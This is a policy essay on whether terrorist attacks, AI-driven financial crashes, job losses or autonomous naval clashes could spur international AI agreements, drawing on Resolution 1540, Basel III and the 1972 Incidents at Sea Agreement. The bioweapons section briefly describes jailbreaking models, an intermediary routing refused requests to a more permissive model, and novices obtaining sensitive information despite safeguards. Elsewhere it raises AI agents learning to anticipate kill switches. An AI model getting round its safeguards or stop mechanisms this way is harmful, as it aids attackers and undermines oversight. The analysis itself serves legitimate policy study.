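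The dates suggest that the Khan affair played a smaller role in producing Resolution 1540 than commentators often claim. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, for instance, names the revelations of February 2004 as a motive alongside the September 2001 attacks. But Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces the negotiations to September 2003, when George W. Bush asked the General Assembly for such a resolution. The five permanent members had a draft by October. Khan's exposure may have hurried the negotiations, and American intelligence had been watching his network for years, so the network may also have influenced the proposal before the public heard of it.

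China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after the drafters removed the word "interdict", which could have suggested a right to stop ships. Pakistan, which held a seat on the Council, also had objections but voted in favour. This was easy because the text addressed only "non-state actors" and, as Datan notes, avoided the question of whether states were responsible for spreading such weapons. Pakistan's leaders could therefore support it while presenting Khan as a private smuggler.

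The Tokyo attack had a narrower effect. In March 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the city's subway, which killed 13 people and left more than 5,000 others seeking medical care, according to Ahmed (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* notes that Japanese police had lacked the legal power to search for or seize the cult's chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had signed two years earlier, would have obliged Japan to pass the missing laws, but it was not yet in force.

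Japan's parliament approved the convention within a month of the attack, and the country completed ratification within six months. The American Senate did not consent until 24 April 1997. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Anniversary of the Sarin Gas Attack in Tokyo, Japan*, cited the attack in urging senators to consent, but warned that the convention would take effect on 29 April without the United States. That deadline probably influenced senators more than an attack in another country two years before.

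### Why terrorism can unite rivals

Rival governments can agree on measures against terrorists because the duties fall mostly on private individuals. A state that outlaws fundraising for terrorists gives up no weapons, and often gains police powers it already wanted. Each permanent member of the Security Council also had its own fears of terrorism in 2001. Russia was fighting in Chechnya, for example, and China was worried about separatists in Xinjiang. An attack by a group without a state also comes close to meeting the condition that no single rival is to blame.

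The Council can bind every state quickly because its resolutions need no ratification. It adopted Resolutions 1373 and 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace, so they override states' other treaty obligations. The Council had normally used Chapter VII to deal with a particular country or conflict. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst call these two resolutions "legislative" because they set general rules, as a treaty would. India objected that fifteen states were making law for everyone and asked who would "monitor the monitors". Some governments would have preferred a treaty but accepted that negotiating one could take years.

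It is uncertain whether the Council could do this again. Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* calls such unity "hard to imagine" today. However, in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, the Council unanimously ordered states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism. A more recent case is less encouraging, because it shows that governments can blame a rival even when a terrorist group has claimed the attack. In March 2024 Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. Russian leaders accused Ukraine of involvement, even though Islamic State had claimed the attack and the United States had warned Russia beforehand.

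### How much AI models help people seeking biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the best experiment so far, found that AI helped only modestly. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling parts of the work of producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 7 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain, though the AI group got further on most intermediate steps. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

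AI helps novices much more with work that needs only a computer than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and that 89.6 percent of those with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is compatible with the smaller gains in hands-on work if practical skill is the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

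Models have improved since mid-2025, so the laboratory trial probably understates what they can do now. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concluded in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that language models could give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. In September, Anthropic stated in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that tests had clearly ruled out that its 2025 models could meaningfully help sophisticated users, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its newest models. It has put stronger safeguards on the newest models.

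Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. In one case, an intermediary set up its service to use another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's safeguards therefore offer limited protection if its competitors are less strict.

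*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70 percent of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. A March 2025 report by the US National Academies, quoted by War on the Rocks, found that AI systems could not design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch, but in August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature. Designing a virus is still only one part of making a weapon. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the usual tests of AI models fall short of measuring the danger of an actual attack.

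### Whether AI would get the blame

After a mass-casualty event, investigators would need to show that it was deliberate, who carried it out, that the attackers used AI, and that they would probably have failed without it. A bombing or gas attack is obviously deliberate, but a disease outbreak may look natural at first. Although the 2001 anthrax letters were plainly an attack, the FBI did not close the case until 2010.

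The last step is the hardest because AI can raise a group's chance of success considerably and still probably not be the reason a given attack succeeded. If AI multiplies the chance of success by R, the share of successful attacks that would have failed without it is 1 − 1/R. When R is 1.4, the best estimate from the laboratory trial, that share is only about 29 percent. R has to exceed 2 before AI is more likely than not to have been decisive, and at 4 the share reaches 75 percent. Nobody has measured R for real attacks, and it would be higher for a group that lacked the knowledge a model could supply.

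Politicians and the public may not wait for such a calculation. A transcript in which a model helped a killer would be easier to understand than a forensic report. But so far, evidence that attackers used AI has not been enough to move states toward a binding agreement. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and the police said he had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion. OpenAI replied that the model had given him only publicly available information. The explosion slightly injured seven people, and no government is known to have sought an international agreement because of it.

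How states responded would depend heavily on which model the attackers had used. If they had jailbroken a commercial model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, the developer might have kept the conversations. Investigators could then see what help the model gave and when. But the same evidence would make the problem look like one company's failure, which its own government could address by ordering better safeguards or closing the service.

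With an openly downloadable model, the only record of its use might be on the attackers' computers, which they could destroy. If investigators recovered that record, the case for common rules would be stronger, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The harm would fit the spillover pattern, since a government could ban the model at home and still face attackers who had downloaded it elsewhere.

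Governments would still blame each other if the terrorists had used a model from a rival country. If terrorists killed Americans with the help of a Chinese model, many in Congress would call for a ban on Chinese AI before anyone called for talks. Beijing could reply that the terrorists were responsible, and that American models had helped criminals too. The Khan affair suggests a way to avoid this dispute, since Pakistan accepted a rule aimed at people like Khan that accused no state. A similar rule would work less well if Washington believed that Beijing had helped the attackers or ignored clear warnings about the model.

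### Limits on spread and controls on DNA

The most likely agreement is a non-proliferation rule, which limits who can obtain a dangerous technology without requiring those who already have it to give it up. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both worked this way. The United States and China could accept such a rule for AI without slowing their own laboratories, and it might even protect their lead. A terrorist attack would also suggest more strongly that the wrong people had obtained a capability than that nobody should have built it.

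A resolution modelled on UN Security Council Resolution 1540 could require every state to make companies test models for dangerous biological abilities before releasing them. States would also have to protect the weights of the most dangerous models from theft and restrict sensitive functions to users whose identity and purpose the company had checked. Anthropic already favours this last measure, because it found that automated filters could not reliably tell a legitimate scientist from a dangerous one.

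The Council might be able to build on Resolution 1540, which requires states to control "related materials". These include technology on national control lists that could help somebody design or produce biological weapons. A government that put a dangerous model on its control list could argue that the resolution already covers it. The drafters were thinking of laboratory equipment and missile parts in 2004, so the Council would probably have to confirm that reading for it to carry much weight.

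Controls on DNA synthesis would be easier still. Companies make DNA to order for researchers, and many screen orders and customers for signs of danger. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists the falling cost of this service, along with AI, among the changes spreading abilities once limited to state programmes. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts gaps in DNA screening among the weaknesses of American protection. One country's law has limited value if buyers can turn to suppliers abroad, so governments have a reason to want the same rule everywhere. Screening also interferes little with AI companies, and because it works whether or not AI gave the attackers their plan, a government could support it before investigators had settled that question.

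Several governments would resist restrictions on AI models. At the 2001 conference on biological weapons, China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted a way to overturn refusals to share technology with them. Pakistan later objected that export lists drawn up by small groups of states could not bind other states. A rule that reserved the best models for a few countries would raise the same objection. It would also hurt companies that publish their models' weights, and could not restrict copies already in circulation.

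Limits on development could still follow. Barnett and Scher, who work at an institute that favours an eventual halt to frontier AI, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the means to stop dangerous AI development would also reduce the risk of terrorism. Their case would be stronger if dangerous abilities kept reaching open models soon after appearing in closed ones, because efforts to control the spread of these abilities would then only delay it. It would be weaker if the attackers had used a small model built for biology, because a cap on training computation set high enough to catch only frontier models would miss it. Bettelheim and Owens report warnings that developers often release such biology models without basic safety assessments.

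### Whether a pandemic would leave time for an agreement

Some researchers who want to halt frontier AI fear that the worst kind of attack, one that caused a severe pandemic, would produce no agreement. Ministers would be busy with hospitals, vaccines and food supplies, and diplomats could not easily meet. AI companies could keep training models, since data centres need few people on site. By the time governments recovered, more powerful systems might exist and it might be too late to restrain them. Investigators might still disagree about whether the disease was natural. The public might also value AI more if it helped find a treatment.

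The argument is strong when applied to long negotiations but weaker when applied to a short Security Council resolution, which a few officials can draft and fifteen ambassadors can adopt. The United States promoted Resolution 1373 while it was recovering from the September 11 attacks and preparing for war in Afghanistan. COVID-19 provides evidence for both sides. The Council took more than three months to agree on a call for ceasefires, but governments opened talks on a pandemic treaty in the second year of the pandemic. Having a draft ready would therefore matter even more after a terrorist attack than after other incidents.

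The argument also applies only to a disease that spreads widely. A chemical attack, or an attack with a biological agent that does not pass between people, could kill thousands while leaving governments able to function. Investigators could examine one site and a known set of suspects, and ministers could turn to prevention within weeks. An attack of that size would probably do more to bring about an agreement than a pandemic that killed far more people.

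## A financial crash or job losses caused by AI

A financial crash can damage every large economy within weeks, even if nobody intended any harm. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the 2007–08 crisis that economic shocks hitting all the major powers alike "offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance". Financial regulators cooperate faster than most officials after a disaster, but their agreements seldom bind states under international law and mostly cover banks and markets. Job losses could hurt more people than a crash without ever forcing governments to act by a certain date.

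### The crisis of 2007–08

American lenders had given mortgages to many people who could not repay them, and banks had bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, banks could not tell which other banks were about to fail, so they stopped lending to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the American financial system, and European governments rescued their own banks. The United States lost almost nine million jobs.

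Two months after Lehman's collapse, G20 leaders held their first summit, in Washington. At their second, in London on 2 April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion to support the world economy. They also replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group founded in 1999, with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which included every G20 country. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for financial risks and coordinate rules.

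The detailed rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks had set up in 1974 after a German bank failed. In 2009 it grew from 13 member countries and territories to 27, adding China among others. In September 2010 its governing body announced the core of Basel III. For every $100 of loans and other assets, weighted by risk, a bank must now have at least $4.50 of its shareholders' money to absorb losses, up from $2. It needs another $2.50 as a buffer, and must limit dividends if it falls short. It must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

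Neither the FSB nor Basel III is based on a treaty, and the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. Members commit to putting the standards into their own law, as the European Union did in 2013, but other members cannot sue a government that fails to do so. The last part of Basel III was supposed to start in January 2023. American regulators did not propose rules for it until that July, and banks then fought the proposal.

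### Why financial regulators avoid treaties

Central bankers and bank supervisors negotiate the Basel Committee's standards. National laws usually already let them set rules for banks, so they can carry out much of what they agree without asking a parliament. A treaty would need ratification in dozens of countries, and every later change might need it again. The Committee changes its standards often and substantially revised Basel III in 2017.

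Banks also have reasons to comply that do not depend on international law. A bank with too little capital pays more to borrow, and foreign regulators can refuse to let it open branches. AI developers face less of this pressure. A company needs no foreign licence to train a model it never releases, and careless testing does not obviously raise its borrowing costs.

Governments have signed financial treaties when they commit public money or want some control over one another's budgets. In 2012, during the euro crisis, the euro countries signed a treaty creating a rescue fund that could lend €500 billion. The same year, 25 EU states signed another that limited their deficits. But these countries were close partners with shared institutions, and most shared a currency, whereas the United States and China have no comparable ties.

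### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. That afternoon one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* summarises a New York Times account of what happened. The sale, worth $4.1 billion, would normally have taken five hours, but the program finished it in 20 minutes. It set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

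At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9 percent below its opening level. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most prices recovered within about 15 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, some at a cent a share.

American regulators approved new trading pauses in June, more than three months before they published their findings on the cause of the crash. These "circuit breakers" required exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). No treaty followed. None was needed, because the losses were brief and mostly American, and American regulators had authority over the exchanges.

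Assigning blame took much longer. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. Investigators had complete trading records, and the software involved was much simpler than today's AI, yet people still disagree about how much Sarao contributed to the crash.

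### How AI could cause a crash

The 2010 program followed a fixed instruction, whereas an AI agent can choose what to sell and when. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of teaching slides on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) explains how such choices could together cause a crisis. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, so most banks and funds will probably use the same ones, along with data from the same few suppliers. They will then tend to notice the same danger at the same time and react in the same way.

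Suppose that each of 100 funds would sell $2 billion of shares if its model gave a warning, and that each model has a 5 percent chance of giving one on a bad day.

| | Every fund has a different, independent model | Every fund has the same model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average sales on a bad day | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of sales above $30 billion | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Sales when the shared model gives a warning | – | $200 billion |

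The average is the same, so a regulator who looked only at ordinary bad days might see no difference. But when everyone sells at once, few buyers remain, and prices fall further than the news justifies. Other AI systems may treat the fall as a new warning and sell too, even though the systems exchange no messages.

Each firm also has a reason to sell first. Danielsson notes that when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse was slow and lost $5.5 billion. AI could shorten this race from days to minutes. Central banks can calm a panic by lending to banks, but their officials need time to meet and decide. An AI system that predicts that help will arrive too late has more reason to sell. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Basel III's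 30-day reserve was not designed for withdrawals that fast.

Dependence on a few providers creates a separate danger, because a failure at one of them could disable many banks at once. The FSB identified this concentration as a key vulnerability in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). An outage is costly but manageable when markets are calm. Danielsson warns that during a panic, other banks may take a missing payment as a sign that the sender is insolvent. A cyberattack could have the same effect, and a hostile government could wait for a panic before launching one.

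Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI could either stabilise the financial system or make it riskier, depending partly on how severe the shock is and what goals firms give their systems. A model that correctly classifies a shock as minor may hold shares or buy more while frightened people are selling.

For now, few firms let AI trade freely. In a British survey in October 2026, 22 percent of responding financial firms had agents with some conditional autonomy and only 2 percent had ones with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England judged that agents had limited use in the most important financial functions. Breeden, one of the Bank's deputy governors, cautions in the speech *Agents of change* (2026) that this could change quickly.

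### Which event people would blame on AI

An "AI crash" could mean a crash caused by AI trading or a fall in the share prices of AI companies. The second kind happened in November 2026. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion in market value (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). By 20 November, the S&P 500 had fallen more than 10 percent from its October record, and the main Japanese and South Korean indexes had each dropped more than 5 percent overnight. Troise and Veiga attribute the fall to doubts about high valuations and heavy spending, and to election victories by candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction (*Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). By 1 December, the index had recovered about half of its loss (AP, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street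 recover*, 2026).

Investors lost a great deal of money without anyone having to believe that an AI system had malfunctioned. The losses would become more dangerous if banks had lent heavily to AI companies in ways that regulators could not see. Such lending is a growing concern. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. A banking crisis that began this way would give governments a reason to restrict loans to AI companies, but not what their models can do. It might make a treaty on frontier models less likely, because ministers would hesitate to burden a struggling industry and developers would have less money for large training runs.

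| Event | What people would probably blame | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A crash caused by AI trading | Bad news, banks and regulators at first, AI after an investigation | Common standards for banks that use AI |
| A fall in AI companies' share prices | Careless investors and lenders | Limits on risky lending |
| Job losses from AI | AI, along with employers, trade and interest rates | Benefits, retraining and taxes in each country |

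A crash caused by AI trading would be an AI incident, but officials would struggle to prove that AI caused it. Business Quarter reports the Bank's warning that AI agents could speed up a run on deposits even if each agent worked as its owner intended. In that case, investigators would find no malfunction. Trading records could show which orders came from AI agents, but not whether human traders would have sold as well. The public may blame AI more readily for job losses, because workers can see the software that now does their work. Economists, however, find it hard to separate AI from other causes.

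### Does equal harm lead to an agreement?

None of China's large banks failed in the 2008 crisis, although Wilkinson and colleagues write that all major economies faced bank failures at the same time. China's economy grew by about 9 percent in 2009, but the country suffered through trade. Its exports fell by about a sixth, and officials estimated that 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs. China still joined the FSB and the Basel Committee, which gave it a voice in rules that Western countries had written without it. The major powers cooperated without having suffered equally, though each needed its own reason to do so.

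Shared harm has also failed to produce cooperation. The Great Depression hurt nearly every industrial economy, and many governments responded by raising tariffs against one another. In June 1933, delegates from 66 countries met in London to agree on a common recovery plan. The conference broke up in July, after Franklin Roosevelt rejected a proposal to stabilise currencies. COVID-19 harmed all the major powers, and they cooperated poorly.

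Wilkinson and colleagues draw a seemingly opposite lesson from WannaCry. They suggest that governments may coordinate more easily after a narrow, technical crisis than after a broad one, because specialists can take charge. The 2008 financial crisis harmed the whole world, but it was technical enough that central bankers who already knew one another could design the remedy. AI has no equally established group of officials with members in both Washington and Beijing and the power to set rules at home.

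An AI crash might not hit the United States and China equally. American banks are likely to rely on American models and Chinese banks on Chinese ones, and Beijing restricts the movement of money across its borders. A crash that began in New York could reach China mainly through lost exports, months later. If investigators traced the crash to a hostile government, the response would probably involve accusations and efforts to recover the money, as it did after the Binance theft of October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea.

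### Would the rules reach frontier models?

Financial regulators have started to write common guidance on AI without waiting for a crash. The Financial Stability Board's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* announces 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI, not for the companies that build it.

The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, went further in a letter published in August (FSB, 2026). He asked G20 governments to prioritise support for safe model release and deployment. He was mainly worried about cyberattacks. But the FSB said it would consider only steps "within its mandate and expertise", and it has no authority over AI laboratories.

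Regulators could oversee AI developers as suppliers to banks. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the financial sector, which brought them under direct oversight. After a crash, regulators could treat the main AI developers the same way. They could require tests before a developer changes a model that banks use, a backup in case the model fails, and a way to switch it off. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

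A stop mechanism can make a panic worse. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four days, because investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. An emergency switch for AI agents could have the same effect if the agents learned to anticipate it.

Rules for suppliers would cover frontier models when banks used them, so they could improve testing and record-keeping at the largest developers. They would not limit training or cover a model that a company kept for its own research, like the one that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach. Governments would have a stronger case for wider rules if the same model failed in banks, hospitals and power companies at once, because banking regulators could not fix that problem alone.

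### Why slow job losses make a weak trigger

In late 2026, there was little sign of a general collapse in demand for workers in the United States. Employers had 7.7 million job openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Particular occupations could still have lost jobs, and we can't tell from that total what will happen as models improve. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will eventually affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, but some of those workers will use AI to do more rather than lose their jobs.

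Job losses usually build up one employer at a time. Each employer can have several reasons for cutting staff, and may prefer to cite new technology rather than admit that sales are weak. Governments can respond at home with unemployment benefits, retraining or taxes. They may also see a rival's use of AI as a reason to adopt it faster, since a country that held back could lose business as well as jobs.

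Governments can respond to gradual job losses with trade barriers rather than treaties. Economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses devastated some towns, but they did not lead to a treaty to protect workers. Instead, the United States imposed broad tariffs on China from 2018. If many Americans came to believe that Chinese AI was taking their jobs, the United States could respond with similar barriers.

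A recession could make job losses from AI much more sudden. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most American losses of routine jobs since the 1980s came during or soon after recessions. Companies may put off replacing workers while business is good, then cut many jobs at once and not refill them. A financial crash could therefore turn a gradual change into a crisis within months, even if AI did not cause the crash. Governments would have clearer evidence that AI was behind the job losses if large employers in several countries gave it as the reason for their cuts.

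Competition could then give governments a reason to want common rules. A country that made companies keep staff or pay a tax on automation might lose investment to countries that did not, much as careful match manufacturers feared losing sales to cheaper rivals. The same worry helped bring about the International Labour Organization, which the Treaty of Versailles created in 1919 amid widespread fear of revolution. Its members adopted a convention on the eight-hour day that year, but the United States has never ratified it.

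Some of the harm could also cross borders, and no single government could correct it. If American AI replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, the Philippines would lose wages and tax revenue while much of the profit went to American companies. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories tried to deal with a related problem by agreeing on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. The deal was political rather than legally binding, and Donald Trump declared in January 2025 that it had no force in the United States. An agreement to share the profits of AI would face the same difficulty, because the country with the most to give up would have to consent.

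Mass unemployment could lead to broader demands than a market crash would. Voters who blamed AI for losing their jobs might want governments to slow the development of more capable models rather than regulate banks' trading systems. In June 2026, as Breeden notes, the G7's leaders asked their finance ministers to consider how AI could affect labour markets, but they asked only for further discussion. China is not in the G7, and neither China nor the United States would readily slow its own companies to protect jobs unless it believed the other would do the same.

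## An accidental clash between rival forces

In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading helped stop automated programs from driving prices down further. Cohen, in *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with two navies whose automated weapons have begun reacting to each other, where nobody could impose a pause because states have no authority above them. There is no public record of an autonomous weapon setting off a peacetime clash between major powers. But older automated systems have contributed to deadly mistakes at sea, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement on dangerous encounters between their ships.

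### From the first hour to the first month

Suppose a Chinese and an American uncrewed vessel are shadowing each other in the South China Sea, two miles from a crewed American supply ship. The American vessel swerves to avoid a fishing boat. The Chinese vessel's software classifies the turn as an attack and launches a missile without an order from its control room. The missile misses its target and hits the supply ship, killing nine sailors.

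In the first hour, the American commander knows where the missile came from but not whether anyone ordered the launch or whether more missiles will follow. The Chinese operators know that they gave no order, but they don't know why the vessel fired. A local officer may have loosened its rules for firing, or the Americans may have fed it false signals. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys lists such deception among the ways autonomous weapons could worsen a crisis, along with false alarms and unexpected interactions between rival programs.

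China could send a message saying the launch was an accident, but the Americans would have no quick way to check that. They would probably be more reassured if China pulled back its other armed vessels, because they could see the withdrawal on radar.

The nine deaths make restraint much harder. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, while Iran had destroyed only a machine. Leys gives a similar example from January 2020, when Iranian missiles hit American bases in Iraq without killing anyone and the United States did not respond in kind.

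Over the first day, American intelligence can look for signs of a wider attack. If Chinese submarines, bombers and missile units are behaving normally, an accident becomes more plausible, and the United States can check this without relying on China's word. The two governments also need to talk, but they have sometimes failed to. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A later minister declined a meeting in November 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

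Within a month, Chinese engineers have probably found the cause in the vessel's records. The United States has only their explanation, unless it has seized the vessel. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. American officers might likewise want to seize the Chinese vessel because it holds the best evidence, but China would then accuse them of stealing military secrets.

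### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and guided the ship's missiles, but the captain decided whether to fire. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that the plane was descending toward the ship and had sent a military code. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly and attributed the errors to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

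Later analyses put more of the blame on the system's design. The main screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings under fire. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number. The old number went to a distant American plane that was descending, so a sailor who looked it up would have seen the wrong aircraft.

On the day of the shooting, the Pentagon told reporters that the airliner had been descending and was outside its air corridor. The investigation, published nearly seven weeks later, contradicted both claims. Many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, and their anger grew when the captain later received a medal for his time in command. Two weeks after the shooting, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think its leaders did so partly because they took the shooting as a sign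 that the United States was entering the war.

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of the people killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, without admitting legal liability. The two countries never reached an agreement on naval encounters. US forces had killed another country's citizens, and everyone knew who had fired, but the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations and no Americans had died.

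### Would the other side believe it?

Cohen describes a scenario, adapted from work by Leys, in which a Russian air defence system shoots down a Turkish plane and Russia blames a malfunction. Turkey cannot check the claim, and a government that had attacked on purpose could use the same excuse. Even if Turkey accepts the explanation, its losses may be severe enough to cause a crisis.

An incident in March 2022 shows why a state might doubt a rival's claim that something was an accident. An Indian missile landed in Pakistan without hurting anyone. Wallin and Reddie (2023) recall in *Time to Act* that India called it an accident, and that people feared Pakistan would respond in kind. India first blamed a "technical malfunction" and turned down Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. That August it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedure. The launch may well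 have been unintended, but India's first explanation left out the human error. No new agreement between the two countries followed.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little a claim of malfunction should change anyone's mind. Suppose American officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. The table gives their revised estimate after each possible Chinese response, taken separately.

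| China's response | Chance of this response after an accident | Chance after a deliberate attack | Revised chance that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Says the vessel malfunctioned | 100% | 80% | 26% |
| Opens the vessel's records | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Refuses to open them | 50% | 95% | 45% |

Claiming that the clash was an accident barely lowers suspicion, because a guilty government would probably say the same. Opening the vessel's records would almost settle the matter, but innocent governments often have good reason to refuse, and refusing makes them look guilty. The records would show how the vessel recognises targets and what makes it shoot, which an enemy could use to deceive it. China could let specialists from a third country examine the records, but it would have to find specialists both sides trusted.

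An "unintended" shot could result from a faulty sensor, or from a vessel correctly following a rule that its officers had written too broadly. In the second case, someone would have approved the conditions for firing without ordering that particular shot. The sailors' families would see little difference between the two cases, and China would be legally responsible in both.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

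In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at dangerously close range, and aircraft from both sides flew low over ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low near an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, the same month that a Soviet destroyer collided with a British carrier and two Soviet sailors died. The resulting agreement was ready for signature in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

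Its main rules cover behaviour on and over the high seas:

- Ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance.
- Ships may not stage mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Captains must use agreed signals to show what they intend to do when ships are close together.
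- Pilots may not stage mock attacks on ships or drop objects near them in a hazardous way.
- Each side must give warning, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that endanger ships or aircraft.
- The two sides exchange information about collisions and other incidents, and meet every year to review the rules.

The agreement is legally binding and took effect on signature. The American government concluded it as an executive agreement, so it did not need the Senate's consent. A naval agreement with China could be concluded the same way.

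Both navies could accept these rules because they gave up very little. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had, what weapons they carried or where on the high seas they sailed. Each navy had crews at risk and complaints about the other. The agreement also needed no inspectors, since a captain could see whether the other side's ship had aimed its guns. Officers discussed violations at the yearly meetings, largely out of public view, so neither government had to defend its reputation in the press. The fast-growing Soviet navy also gained recognition as an equal.

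The rules could not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union claimed those waters, and the agreement applied only to the high seas. But officers in both navies credited the agreement with making routine encounters safer, and CNAS (2021), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites it as an example of superpower cooperation to avoid miscalculation.

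The agreement followed years of near-misses and a few deaths, not a single triggering incident, and Moscow took more than two years to agree to talks. Improving relations around 1972 also helped, since Richard Nixon was in Moscow to sign arms control agreements the same week this one was signed.

### Rules for vessels without crews

It is unclear how the 1972 agreement applies to uncrewed systems. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's manoeuvres would have violated the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

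China and the United States have weaker rules to build on. A 1998 agreement set up regular meetings between their militaries on maritime safety. A 2014 memorandum added non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters between ships, and the two countries extended these to aircraft in 2015. Officers reviewed the rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

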